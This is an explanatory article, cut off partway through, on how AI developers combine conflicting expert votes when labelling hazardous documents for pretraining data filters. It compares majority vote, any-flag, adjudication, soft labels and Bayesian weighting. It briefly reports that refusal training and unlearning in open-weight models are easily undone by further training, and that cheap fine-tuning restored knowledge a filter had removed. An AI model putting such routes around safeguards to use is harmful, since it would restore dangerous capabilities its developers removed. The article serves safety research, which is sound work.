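# How to combine conflicting expert hazard labels when training document classifiers

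## What hazard labels are and how a filter uses them

Pretraining data filtering is a safety measure in which a language model's developer removes selected documents from the training text before training starts. Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn to predict the next word in a very large corpus of web pages, scientific papers and code. A model that has never been trained on a detailed account of how to make a biological weapon should be less able to help someone make one.

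Developers' other options act on a model that already holds the knowledge. They can train it to refuse dangerous questions, or apply unlearning, a further round of training meant to scramble what the model knows about a subject. Both are easy to undo once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone can then continue the training on text they choose. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes unlearning as quick to undo and filtering as more resistant. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calls filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models. In its experiments on protein models, however, about 80 dollars' worth of computing was enough to restore what the filter had removed.

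Every such filter learns from hazard labels, which are judgments about whether a document contains knowledge that should stay out of training data. This is a narrower question than whether the document covers a dangerous subject. A history of smallpox eradication covers one, but hardly anyone would want it removed. Most people qualified to make these judgments are specialists in biosecurity or computer security, and they often disagree. A developer who has asked several of them about the same document needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns their votes into the single label the filter learns from.

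### How a document filter works

No panel of experts can read a whole training corpus. The corpus that *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered for biological hazards held about 410 million documents for the main stage of training alone. Developers therefore start with a sample, in this case just under 200,000 documents, which people or a large language model have labelled. They use it to train a small classifier, a program that reads a text and returns a score between 0 and 1. Training brings the scores as close as possible to the labels, so that documents labelled hazardous score near 1 and the rest score near 0. The developer then runs the classifier over the entire corpus and removes every document that scores above a chosen value, the removal threshold.

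O'Brien and colleagues first screened the corpus with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which took less computation than running the classifier. Only documents with at least two of the terms, 8.42% of the total, went on to the classifier. In the strictest version of the filter, the team skipped the classifier and dropped all of those documents. Long documents went through the classifier in pieces, and the team removed the whole document if any piece scored above the threshold. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training, even at its most compute-intensive.

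Choosing the threshold is as much a policy decision as a technical one. On the text for the last stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed about 5% of documents at a threshold of 0.0105 and about 2% at 0.5. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported their main result at a threshold of 0.939. Glarou and Jaggi set a quota instead of a score. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, ranked documents by medical content, and removed the highest-ranked ones until a fifth of the text was gone. They point out that removing more text removes more of what the model should not learn, but also more of what it should.

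### Counting a filter's errors

Suppose that a corpus of 100,000 documents contains 100 hazardous ones, and that a filter sorts it as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Recall is the fraction of hazardous documents that the filter catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-flag rate is the fraction of harmless documents that it marks as hazardous, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the fraction of marked documents that are hazardous, here 90 of 1,089, or about 8%.

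The 999 harmless documents are the collateral removal. Much of it will be ordinary science, since a classifier is most likely to err on text that resembles its target. Chen and colleagues saw the main harm from over-aggressive filtering in chemistry and biology. O'Brien and colleagues accepted some of this loss because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. EleutherAI acknowledges in its plain-language blog post about the work, *Deep Ignorance*, that the filter also removed "significant amounts of benign data".

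A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-flag rate sounds accurate, yet eleven of every twelve documents it removes in this example are harmless. The reason is rarity. Write π for the share of documents that are hazardous, r for recall and f for the false-flag rate. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

and false flags outnumber true ones as soon as f exceeds πr / (1 − π). In the example that point lies at about 0.09%, so a filter that wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand already removes more harmless documents than hazardous ones. If one document in ten were hazardous, the same filter would reach a precision of 91%.

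How rare hazardous documents are in practice is uncertain. In *BioTIER*, a set of test questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) define a top tier of biological knowledge that they want kept out of training data altogether. They describe it only as a "tiny fraction" of a literature of tens of millions of articles. Hazardous documents are much more common in test sets. They made up more than a third of O'Brien and colleagues' test set, where the list of terms had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Neither the proportion nor the precision applies to the training corpus. Hazardous documents are surely scarcer there, which would lower the precision, but the harmless documents in the test set were largely scientific papers and web pages that already contained listed terms, which makes them harder to classify than ordinary web text.

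Labels have their own recall, separate from the recall of the filter trained on them. If experts mark only 70 of 100 hazardous documents as hazardous, a classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly will miss the other 30, but its recall measured against those labels will still be 100%.

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that three in ten of the documents it scores at 0.3 are positive. A classifier can rank documents well without being calibrated. It could score every hazardous document above every harmless one and still give none of them more than 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 would then miss every hazardous document, but a suitable lower one would work well. For the same reason, we cannot tell from the thresholds of 0.0105 and 0.939 which team was more cautious. Calibration also depends on who labelled the documents and by what rule, because a document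 is positive only according to some set of labels.

### Five votes and four rules

For example, five experts might read a review article that covers how a family of animal viruses passes between host species and includes a section on laboratory methods. Two might vote to flag it and three might vote not to.

Majority vote labels a document hazardous if more than half of its reviewers flag it. Two of the article's five reviewers flagged it, so its label is 0, and the classifier learns from it as an example of harmless science. The any-flag rule requires just one flag, so the same article gets a label of 1 and the classifier learns from it as an example of hazardous text.

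Adjudication sends the disputed document to a senior expert, or back to the five reviewers for discussion, and the label then depends on who adjudicates. One virologist may label the article 0 because any graduate student knows the methods, while another may label it 1 because it gathers scattered steps in one place.

A soft label is a training target between 0 and 1 that records how the reviewers split. It is usually the vote share, the fraction of reviewers who flagged the document. Here, two of the five reviewers flagged it, so the soft label is 0.4.

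Majority vote, the any-flag rule and adjudication all reduce the experts' judgments to a yes or a no, which loses some of the information in them. With five experts, majority vote gives a document with two flags the same label as one with none, and the any-flag rule gives a document with one flag the same label as one with five. A soft label preserves these differences but postpones the decision to keep the document in the corpus or remove it. If the trained classifier scores the review article at 0.4, a threshold of 0.3 removes it and a threshold of 0.5 keeps it.

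The four rules agree on a document when all five experts flag it or none do, so the choice of rule matters only for disputed documents. Its effect on the filter as a whole depends on how many documents are disputed and how many similar texts in the corpus the classifier will classify based on what it learned from them.

### Where published filters got their labels

None of the papers on the best-known published filters reports several expert votes on the same document, so the developers do not seem to have faced this choice.

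O'Brien and colleagues began with papers from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that subject experts wrote to test for knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but harmless in itself. The benchmark comes with 24,453 papers that represent hazardous biology, including those its makers drew questions from, and 66,360 papers on general biology. A paper's label therefore depends on how the makers used it to build the benchmark. They also used keywords to exclude papers on the questions' topics from the general set, which probably removed many papers that experts would have disagreed about.

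Almost all of this material was scientific prose, unlike a web corpus. The team therefore had one language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams or articles, and had a larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, judge about 75,000 web documents. The hazardous class in the final training set consisted of 15,231 original papers, 45,801 rewritten copies and 6,485 web documents that the models had supplied. Each copy kept its original's label, so a doubtful judgment about one paper entered the training set four times, even if the rewriting had removed the doubtful passage.

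Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they compared six classification methods on synthetic ones. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a variant trained without refusals produced the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The best method, a large model with written instructions on what to flag, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.96. But when the team added it as a second step in filtering the real corpus, a language model trained on the filtered corpus did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also read samples of what the classifier had flagged and found the flags correct, but this checks only precision and cannot reveal harmful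 documents that the classifier missed.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, likewise used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, label 128,000 documents, then trained a document classifier on those labels. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.94 on held-out text, which measures how well it agrees with Claude's labels, not how well it would agree with a physician's.

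Two of Rathi and Radford's experiments bear on how much bad labels harm filtering. In one, they flipped some of the filter's decisions at random, and even a small rise in the error rate made filtering clearly less effective. The size of the effect may differ for expert disagreement, which is not random and presumably concentrates on borderline texts. In the other experiment, which is closer to the present problem, they trained a stronger classifier on labels produced by a weak one. The stronger classifier did better than the weak one at classifying single tokens (words or parts of words), but consistently worse at classifying whole documents. If the document result holds for hazard labels, a developer cannot count on the classifier to correct the aggregation rule's mistakes.

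Later filters mostly avoid human judgment of individual documents. Maiwald and colleagues removed protein sequences that a public taxonomy lists as viral. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) takes its virology texts from a biomedical archive and its cybersecurity texts from categories of the preprint server arXiv, where authors choose the category for their own papers. Such labels take little effort to produce, are easy to reproduce, and involve no conflicting expert judgments to reconcile. However, they identify a document's subject rather than its hazard, so a filter may remove a paper on vaccine uptake along with one on enhancing a virus. Commercial developers disclose less about their filters. According to the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), their model cards often omit even the amount of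 data filtered.

In related projects, several experts have judged the same item. The closest case is *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), for which domain experts labelled 491 web pages and discussed their disagreements, a form of adjudication. However, the pages were used to test filters for general web harms such as ideological content, and the experts were not judging dangerous biology. For *SciHazard* (2026), three experts independently rated each of 173 high-risk scientific questions together with a language model's answer. The 15 specialists behind BioTIER admitted a question to their set only by consensus, after three rounds of review. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, two annotators decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences, considering the harm of both keeping and removing it. A hazard label should answer almost the same question,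 but these annotators were linguistics students.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing the four rules on expert hazard labels for training documents. Most of the evidence on how the rules behave comes from fields where asking several experts about the same case is a more established practice, mainly medicine and legal document review.

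## How much hazard reviewers disagree, and why

Biosecurity experts already make judgments much like hazard labels when they review research. Funders and universities ask them to identify "dual-use research of concern", meaning life science work whose results someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm. Under US policy, institutions do this in groups of at least five reviewers. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, measured how much individual reviewers agree about the same work.

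### Eighteen experts and four projects

Greene and colleagues surveyed 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students in 2021 about four projects from iGEM, an annual synthetic biology competition for student teams. One project used insects to spread viruses that protect crops from bacteria, another extended the genetic code, a third made a fungus better at killing cockroaches, and the fourth engineered bacteria to produce the drug psilocybin. Participants could assess as many projects as they liked. For each, they read four to eight pages of background, answered questions adapted from the US government's guide for reviewers, and rated the overall risk from 1 to 5. They then said which of eight precautions they would endorse, from extra training to stopping the project. Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project.

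On two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the scale's five points. Two randomly chosen experts assessing the same project agreed on 60% of the precautions. They agreed more often about modifying or stopping a project (81%), because few experts endorsed either, and less often about the milder precautions (53%). No expert wanted to stop the genetic-code project or the cockroach project, but two of eight wanted to stop the insect project and one of eight wanted to stop the psilocybin project. Greene and colleagues calculate that a five-person panel could easily have missed either minority by chance. A majority vote would have let all four projects continue, while the any-flag rule would have stopped two.

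The 60% agreement is close to what guessing would produce. The experts endorsed an average of 2.43 of the eight precautions, or about 30%. Two people who each ticked 30% of the boxes at random would agree on about 58% of them, mostly by leaving the same boxes empty.

Greene and colleagues found no evidence that experts' risk ratings varied less than students', although they had expected this because experts could draw on a common body of knowledge. They also asked both groups what percentage of current synthetic biology research has the potential to be dual-use research of concern. The experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100%, even though everyone had the government's definition for reference. The average answers were nearly the same (46% for experts, 48% for students), but the experts' answers varied more.

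These results probably overstate how often experts would disagree about documents sampled from a training corpus. Greene and colleagues deliberately chose borderline projects, helped by a pilot survey of other experts, and the competition's rules exclude much obviously high-risk work. Most web documents are obviously harmless. But the aggregation rule matters only for disputed documents, and borderline cases represent those better than a random sample would.

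The participants also judged alone, whereas real panels discuss, and Greene and colleagues expect discussion to reduce the variation. This matters less for a developer who collects independent votes. A larger difference is that the participants judged projects, while a developer labels documents. Reviewers can ask a team to change or supervise its project, but a developer can only keep or remove a finished document. The study was also small, with 18 experts, all from North America or Europe.

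### Measuring agreement in legal document review

Lawyers have measured such disagreement for longer, on a task closer in form to labelling documents. In a civil lawsuit, one side can request documents from the other. Reviewers read long runs of text and apply a written definition to decide whether each document is responsive, meaning that it falls under the request.

Barnett and Godjevac (2011), in *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, analysed a trial in which a company gave the same documents to seven teams of attorneys. Every team had about three hours of training on the case and the same coding manual. They judged 12,130 "families", each an email and its attachments. The strictest team marked 23% of the families responsive and the most inclusive marked 54%. All seven teams agreed on only 43% of the families.

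Each number of flags from one to seven accounted for between 8% and 10% of the families, so lone dissenters do not explain this result. A majority vote across the seven judgments would have counted 39% of the families as responsive, compared with 66% under the any-flag rule.

The judgments of two of the teams, A and B, show how the common measures of agreement work.

| | B: responsive | B: not responsive | Total |
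|---|---|---|---|
| A: responsive | 3,698 | 153 | 3,851 |
| A: not responsive | 2,872 | 5,407 | 8,279 |
| Total | 6,570 | 5,560 | 12,130 |

Raw agreement is the fraction of families on which both teams gave the same answer, here (3,698 + 5,407) / 12,130, or 75%. Overlap, also known as the Jaccard index, leaves out the families that neither team flagged. It is the number that both flagged divided by the number that at least one flagged:

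overlap = 3,698 / (3,698 + 153 + 2,872) = 0.55.

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. Team A flagged 31.7% of the families and Team B flagged 54.2%. Had they flagged families independently of each other at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.317 × 0.542 + 0.683 × 0.458, or 48.5%. Kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (0.751 − 0.485) / (1 − 0.485) = 0.52.

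A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 across pairs of the seven teams. Greene and colleagues' experts agreed 60% of the time, compared with 58% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.05.

The choice of agreement measure matters especially when positives are rare, as hazardous documents are. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) re-analysed a review of documents from the opioid industry. A subject expert found 73 responsive documents in a random sample of 1,000. Junior contract lawyers had missed 34% of those, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents the lawyers had marked responsive. The overlap between the two sets of documents marked responsive was 0.322. Yet these figures imply a raw agreement of about 90%, because the expert and the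 lawyers agreed that most documents were not responsive. A report that two experts agreed on 90% of hazard labels is therefore little evidence that they agree on which documents are hazardous.

Low overlap between professional reviewers is normal in this field. It ranged from 0.158 to 0.350 in earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman compiled. When the same expert judged the same documents at different times, the overlap was much higher, from 0.602 to 0.806.

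Those higher figures come from *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017), in which a single archivist repeated part of his own work. He had reviewed 401,960 emails from the administration of a Virginia governor. More than two years later, he judged 2,798 of them again without seeing his earlier decisions and contradicted himself on 901. The sample was stratified, so this rate does not apply to the whole collection.

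Even a careful expert applies his own standard inconsistently, but the gap between 0.35 and 0.60 suggests that most disagreement comes from differences between reviewers. This comparison is loose because it involves one archivist and other professional reviewers who worked on other collections. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (Demeester, Aly and colleagues, 2015) reports the same pattern within a single collection of web search results, where assessors disagreed with each other much more than with themselves.

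### Error or opinion

Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, tried to find out how many disagreements between reviewers are errors and how many are reasonable differences of opinion. They used judgments from a 2009 research exercise at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which law students and contract attorneys judged 49,285 documents against seven mock requests. Participating research teams could appeal any judgment to the senior lawyer who had written the guidelines for that request. The senior lawyers overturned 2,652 of the original judgments.

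Grossman and Cormack reread samples of these documents and sorted them into clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive and arguable. They concluded that the senior lawyer had been clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%, with about 5% arguable, although they had expected most to be arguable. One clear error was the first reviewer's failure to flag an email about shredding when the request was for documents about the destruction of records. One arguable document was a message about deleting redundant copies of a list, which the guidelines did not clearly include or exclude.

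They also ran a small experiment to show that a question can have a correct answer even when people disagree about it. Eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges in the field, tried to pick out which of 25 T-shaped figures were taller than wide, without using a ruler. Hardly any two of them gave the same set of answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. Height and width differed by more than 5% in every figure, so measuring with a ruler would have given the correct answer each time.

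Grossman and Cormack's estimate that only one overturned judgment in twenty was arguable is probably too low for disagreements in general. They looked only at successful appeals, and teams had most reason to appeal where they expected to win, which favours clear mistakes. Grossman had also been the senior lawyer for one of the requests. When she judged ten of her documents again without seeing her earlier decisions, she upheld five, reversed three and called two arguable. These ten were harder than most, because Cormack had either disagreed with her or found the answer arguable. The estimate also depends on detailed guidelines from one authority, and experts who label hazardous documents may have nothing comparable.

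Barnett and Godjevac read their own data the other way. They think that documents vary in how responsive they are, and that each team draws the line between yes and no in a different place. The table above fits this reading. Teams A and B disagreed on 3,025 families, and Team B had flagged 2,872 of them. If the teams had been equally careful and made random mistakes, the disagreements would have split about evenly. Team B apparently set a lower bar, and it flagged nearly everything that Team A did. This does not show that either bar was correct, or that no correct bar exists. The players who judged the T shapes also differed in how readily they called one tall, and two of them picked none.

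Machine-learning researchers have the same dispute about labels in general. The conventional approach is to treat a minority vote as an error and remove it, either by majority vote or by discarding the items on which people disagree. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject the underlying assumption that every item has a single correct label. They argue that interpretation is subjective and that the answers of many annotators together show the range of reasonable readings. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) adds that most projects would miss this range because they use too few annotators or merge the answers by majority vote. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on annotation from 2020 to 2025, call the resulting pattern a "consensus trap".

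Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts majority vote where people largely agree on the answer, such as whether a picture contains a bird. She separates errors, such as lapses of attention, from what she calls human label variation, in which annotators give their best judgment and more than one answer is plausible. She considers this variation information that a single label throws away. She notes that telling the two apart in practice is still an open problem.

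Plank's distinction suits hazard labels better than Aroyo and Welty's broader claim that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative". Aroyo and Welty worked mainly with the meaning of sentences, which plausibly consists only of readers' interpretations. A hazard label depends partly on facts that are true regardless of interpretation, such as whether a laboratory method works, and partly on a judgment about how much risk is too much, which no fact about the document can settle.

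### Four reasons for a split vote

Two of the five experts flagged the review article from the previous section, on how a family of viruses passes between animal species. At least four situations could have produced that vote, and each calls for a different response.

One of the three experts who voted against flagging may have made a mistake. Perhaps she was near the end of a long batch and skipped the section on laboratory methods. If she had read it, the vote would have been three to two for flagging, and the majority label would have changed from 0 to 1. The article has a correct label, which she could find by rereading it. More votes would also help if reviewers make mistakes independently of one another. The any-flag rule would have caught this article despite her mistake, but it would also turn one reviewer's mistaken flag on a harmless paper into a hazardous label.

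In the second situation, the two experts who flagged the article have worked with these viruses and recognise that one of the methods removes an obstacle their colleagues have never met. There is a right answer here too, since the method either helps or does not, but most of the panel cannot see it. Adding reviewers with the same gap in their knowledge would only make the wrong majority larger. Cormack and Grossman (2017) state that a majority comes closer to the truth if each judgment is more likely to be right than wrong, whatever the other judgments are.

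Specialist knowledge can also lower an estimate of risk. Greene and colleagues' experts rated the projects' risk lower than the students did (an average of 2.32 against 2.93), possibly because the experts had more often seen promising ideas fail. To get the right label in such cases, the developer has to either find out who knows the subject and give that person's vote more weight, or let the reviewers discuss the document.

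The third possibility is that the instructions are unclear. Suppose they do not say whether an article that only collects published methods counts as hazardous. Two experts assume that it does and three that it does not, though all five have read the article carefully and understood it. Something similar may have happened with the psilocybin project, which the students rated at 3.50 on average and the experts at 1.80. Greene and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagreed about whether making illegal drugs is a dual-use issue, and that a sentence in the instructions could have settled the question.

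Counting votes is a poor way to resolve disagreements caused by an unclear definition. It decides each document separately, so two nearly identical articles can get opposite labels because different experts reviewed them. The developer should decide what the definition covers, amend the instructions and ask the experts to relabel the affected documents.

Finally, the five experts may agree on everything except how much risk is acceptable. All of them think that the article would save a trained reader a few weeks of searching and that vaccine researchers rely on it. Two consider the risk too high and three do not. Neither more careful reading nor more expertise would change any of their votes. Greene and colleagues point out that anyone who reviews dual-use research must decide whether its risks are low enough to accept, and that reviewers' personal thresholds may differ from one another's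 and from the public's.

In this last case an aggregation rule selects a threshold, because there is no right answer to recover. Suppose that all five experts put the article's risk at 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the lowest risk at which they would remove a document is 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 respectively. The first two experts flag the article. Majority vote applies the middle threshold, 4, and keeps it. The any-flag rule applies the lowest, 2, and removes it. Adjudication by a senior expert applies that expert's own threshold. The vote share, 0.4, is the fraction of the five thresholds that are at or below the article's risk, and using it as the label postpones the choice of threshold.

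None of these labels is more accurate than the others. A developer can defend one only by saying how bad it is to miss a hazardous document compared with losing a harmless one, and whose tolerance for risk should count. Greene and colleagues propose that regulators set a common, conservative threshold for dual-use research, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for accidents at power plants, though they concede that the risk of misuse is much harder to model. If a developer wrote such a threshold into the labelling instructions, experts would be judging whether a document exceeds a stated level of risk, which they could get right or wrong, rather than voting on their own tolerance.

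Most disputes will mix these causes, and the votes alone do not show how much each one contributes. Developers can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency within each person by showing experts some of the same documents again after a few months, as Cormack and Grossman did with the archivist. They can also ask for a reason with each vote. Greene and colleagues recommend that reviewers name the specific harm and how it would come about, which would distinguish an expert who sees a danger that others missed from one who sees the same danger but tolerates it less. Plank urges researchers to keep every annotator's individual label, along with details such as the time taken and the annotator's stated uncertainty. Developers need to do this from the start, because they cannot reconstruct the votes from a file that holds only the final labels.

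## Majority vote and votes weighted by reviewer accuracy

The simplest way to combine several experts' votes is to count the flags and label a document hazardous if the count reaches a set threshold. The threshold is one flag under the any-flag rule, more than half the panel under majority vote, and the whole panel under unanimity. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (Jung and Lease, 2012) treats majority vote as only the default setting of such a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but flags more harmless documents.

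One formula gives the errors of all these rules. Suppose that n experts review a document and that each flags it with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least k of them flag it is

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i experts out of n. For a hazardous document, p is the experts' recall, and the formula gives the recall of the labels. For a harmless document, p is the experts' false-flag rate, and the formula gives the false-flag rate of the labels.

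### Three experts and 10,000 documents

Suppose three experts each read the same 10,000 documents, of which 100 are hazardous, and each expert catches 80% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Majority vote labels a document hazardous when at least two experts flag it (k = 2). If the experts' errors are independent, the labels have a recall of 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or 89.6%.

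| Rule | Flags needed | Hazardous documents labelled hazardous (of 100) | Harmless documents labelled hazardous (of 9,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert alone | 1 of 1 | 80.0 | 495 | 14% |
| Any-flag | 1 of 3 | 99.2 | 1,412 | 7% |
| Majority | 2 of 3 | 89.6 | 72 | 56% |
| Unanimity | 3 of 3 | 51.2 | 1 | 98% |

Majority vote is the only one of the three panel rules that both misses fewer hazardous documents and flags fewer harmless ones than a single expert. The any-flag rule catches nearly all hazardous documents but flags almost three times as many harmless ones as a single expert would. The unanimity rule flags almost no harmless documents but misses nearly half of the hazardous ones.

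The reasoning behind majority vote goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. If three experts each miss a fifth of the hazardous documents, and their errors are independent, their majority vote misses only about a tenth, because at least two of them must miss the same document. Larger panels miss even fewer.

Condorcet's argument holds only if there is a right answer, and there is none when experts disagree only about how much risk to accept. The experts' errors must also be independent. Suppose all the wrong flags fall on a borderline tenth of the harmless documents, and each expert has a 50% chance of flagging each document in that tenth. Each expert's false-flag rate is still 5%, but majority vote now flags 495 harmless documents, as many as a single expert does.

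Finally, the experts must be right more often than not. Overall accuracy is a poor test of this when hazardous documents are rare, because an expert who never flags anything still labels 99% of the documents in the example correctly. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore restates Condorcet's theorem with a separate condition for each class. For hazardous documents, the condition amounts to the panel's average recall exceeding one half. Below one half, voting lowers recall. If each expert catches only 40% of a subtle kind of hazardous document, a majority vote of three catches 35%.

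### When the majority knows less

A panel's average catch rate can fall below one half even if one member is excellent. Suppose a virologist and two generalists review a batch of virology papers. The virologist catches 90% of the hazardous papers and each generalist catches 20%, for an average of 43%. All three wrongly flag 5% of the harmless papers. Majority vote then catches only 33% of the hazardous papers, because the virologist's flag has no effect unless at least one generalist also flags the paper. Using the virologist's labels alone would catch almost three times as many, but would raise the false-flag rate from 0.7% to 5%.

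Most of the evidence that majority vote overrides better-informed people comes from research on offensive language. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) studied texts that were each rated by five annotators from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). They trained a model to predict each annotator's rating. Its predictions were off by 0.88 points on average when it had only the text. Adding the annotator's demographic details and answers to questions about online experience reduced the error by 22%, to 0.69. Random lapses of attention would not be predictable from this information, so at least some of the disagreement was systematic.

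Fleisig and colleagues were most interested in annotators who belong to the group that a text targets. These annotators are often a small minority, so a majority vote can hide their views. The experiments do not establish that these annotators are right when they disagree with the majority. Fleisig and colleagues argue that the targeted group's views deserve particular attention because its members bear the harm and usually know most about it. Only the second reason applies to hazard labels, because a virologist knows more about viruses than the rest of the panel but has no more to lose from a pandemic.

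Later work has found similar patterns. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) is closer to the present problem because its annotators judged whether content was safe. It compared rules derived from different demographic groups' judgments with rules derived from the majority vote. The majority's rules were closer to those of the larger groups, such as white annotators and annotators with a college degree. To correct this, the study proposes adding the smaller groups' own rules to the majority's. Each rule can only make content count as more unsafe, so this works rather like an any-flag rule applied to groups instead of individuals. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped annotators by how often they agreed and modelled each group separately. On subjective language tasks, this predicted labels better than training on majority votes.

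Quality control can exclude a knowledgeable minority before anyone counts the votes. The review *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that projects can reach a high agreement score by dropping divergent annotators or labels. If a developer required a minimum kappa from the virology panel and replaced whoever agreed least with the others, the virologist would be replaced first.

### What a vote is worth

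Counting votes treats them all as equally informative. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how informative each vote is. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a document is hazardous divided by the probability that it is harmless.

Before anyone reads a document in the three-expert example, the odds that it is hazardous are 1 to 99. Each expert flags 80% of hazardous documents and 5% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. A vote against flagging multiplies them by 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21. For a document with two flags and one vote against, the odds are therefore

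(1 / 99) × 16 × 16 × 0.21 ≈ 0.54,

which is a probability of about 35%.

| Flags (of 3) | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents | Probability of hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 8,488 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 9.6 | 1,340 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 38.4 | 71 | 35% |
| 3 | 51.2 | 1 | 98% |

A document with one flag is slightly less likely to be hazardous than one that nobody has read (0.7% against 1%), since the two votes against it outweigh the flag. A document with two flags is probably harmless, yet majority vote gives it the same label as a document with three. This loss of information is one reason why classifiers trained on majority labels tend to be poorly calibrated, as Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026) show in *How many labelers do you have?*

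If the developer in this example wanted only to minimise labelling errors, it should require unanimity, which makes 50 errors compared with 82 for majority vote. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out when majority vote makes as few errors as any rule could, even one based on perfect knowledge of the reviewers' error rates. They first assume that all reviewers are equally accurate and err equally often on both classes. Majority vote is then optimal only if the reviewers' error rate is lower than the share of the rarer class. For example, if 1% of documents are hazardous, each reviewer would have to be wrong less than 1% of the time. This is because when a document is flagged by a majority of one, the other votes cancel out, so the result is no more reliable than a single reviewer's flag.

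However, minimizing the number of errors is a poor goal for hazard labels. In one of Purificato and colleagues' simulations, a rare class made up a tenth of the items. Majority vote labelled 68% of all items correctly and the best possible rule 92%, but assigning every item to the common class would have scored 90% without finding any rare ones. A developer who wants to keep hazardous text out of training data presumably considers missing a hazardous document worse than losing a harmless one. In the three-expert example, majority vote is better than unanimity if a miss is at least about twice as bad as a false flag. The any-flag rule is better still only if a miss is at least about 140 times as bad, because the documents with only one flag include about 140 harmless ones for every hazardous one.

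These figures depend heavily on how common hazardous documents are in the labelled sample. If the developer had selected suspicious-looking documents so that one in ten was hazardous, two flags would imply a probability of 86% and one flag 7%. Someone who applies probabilities from such a sample to the whole corpus will overestimate the hazard.

Bayes' rule also handles experts who differ in accuracy. Suppose one in ten papers in the virology batch is hazardous. If the virologist flags a paper and both generalists do not, the probability that it is hazardous is 59%. If both generalists flag it and the virologist does not, the probability is 16%. Majority vote would choose the less likely label in both cases. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives a similar example, in which two of three annotators assign an item to the less common category. They have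 an 11% chance of being right, partly because the category is uncommon and partly because the third annotator rarely misses items in that category.

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so this procedure is a weighted vote in which each expert has one weight for flagging a document and another for not flagging it. The developer can therefore learn from experts with unusual standards. If a strict reviewer flags 95% of hazardous documents and 30% of harmless ones, her flag only triples the odds that a document is hazardous, but the absence of her flag lowers them by a factor of 14. Passonneau and Carpenter likewise note that biased annotators may agree poorly with everyone else and still provide a lot of information.

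### The Dawid–Skene method

These calculations use the experts' error rates, which a developer usually doesn't know. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them from the votes alone. They worked with patient records, where doctors may record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows the true answer.

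The method relies on regularities in each person's votes. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) criticises majority vote for treating an annotator's judgments on different items as unrelated, although they often reflect the same biases. The Dawid–Skene method uses those biases, and proceeds as follows:

1. Give every document a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
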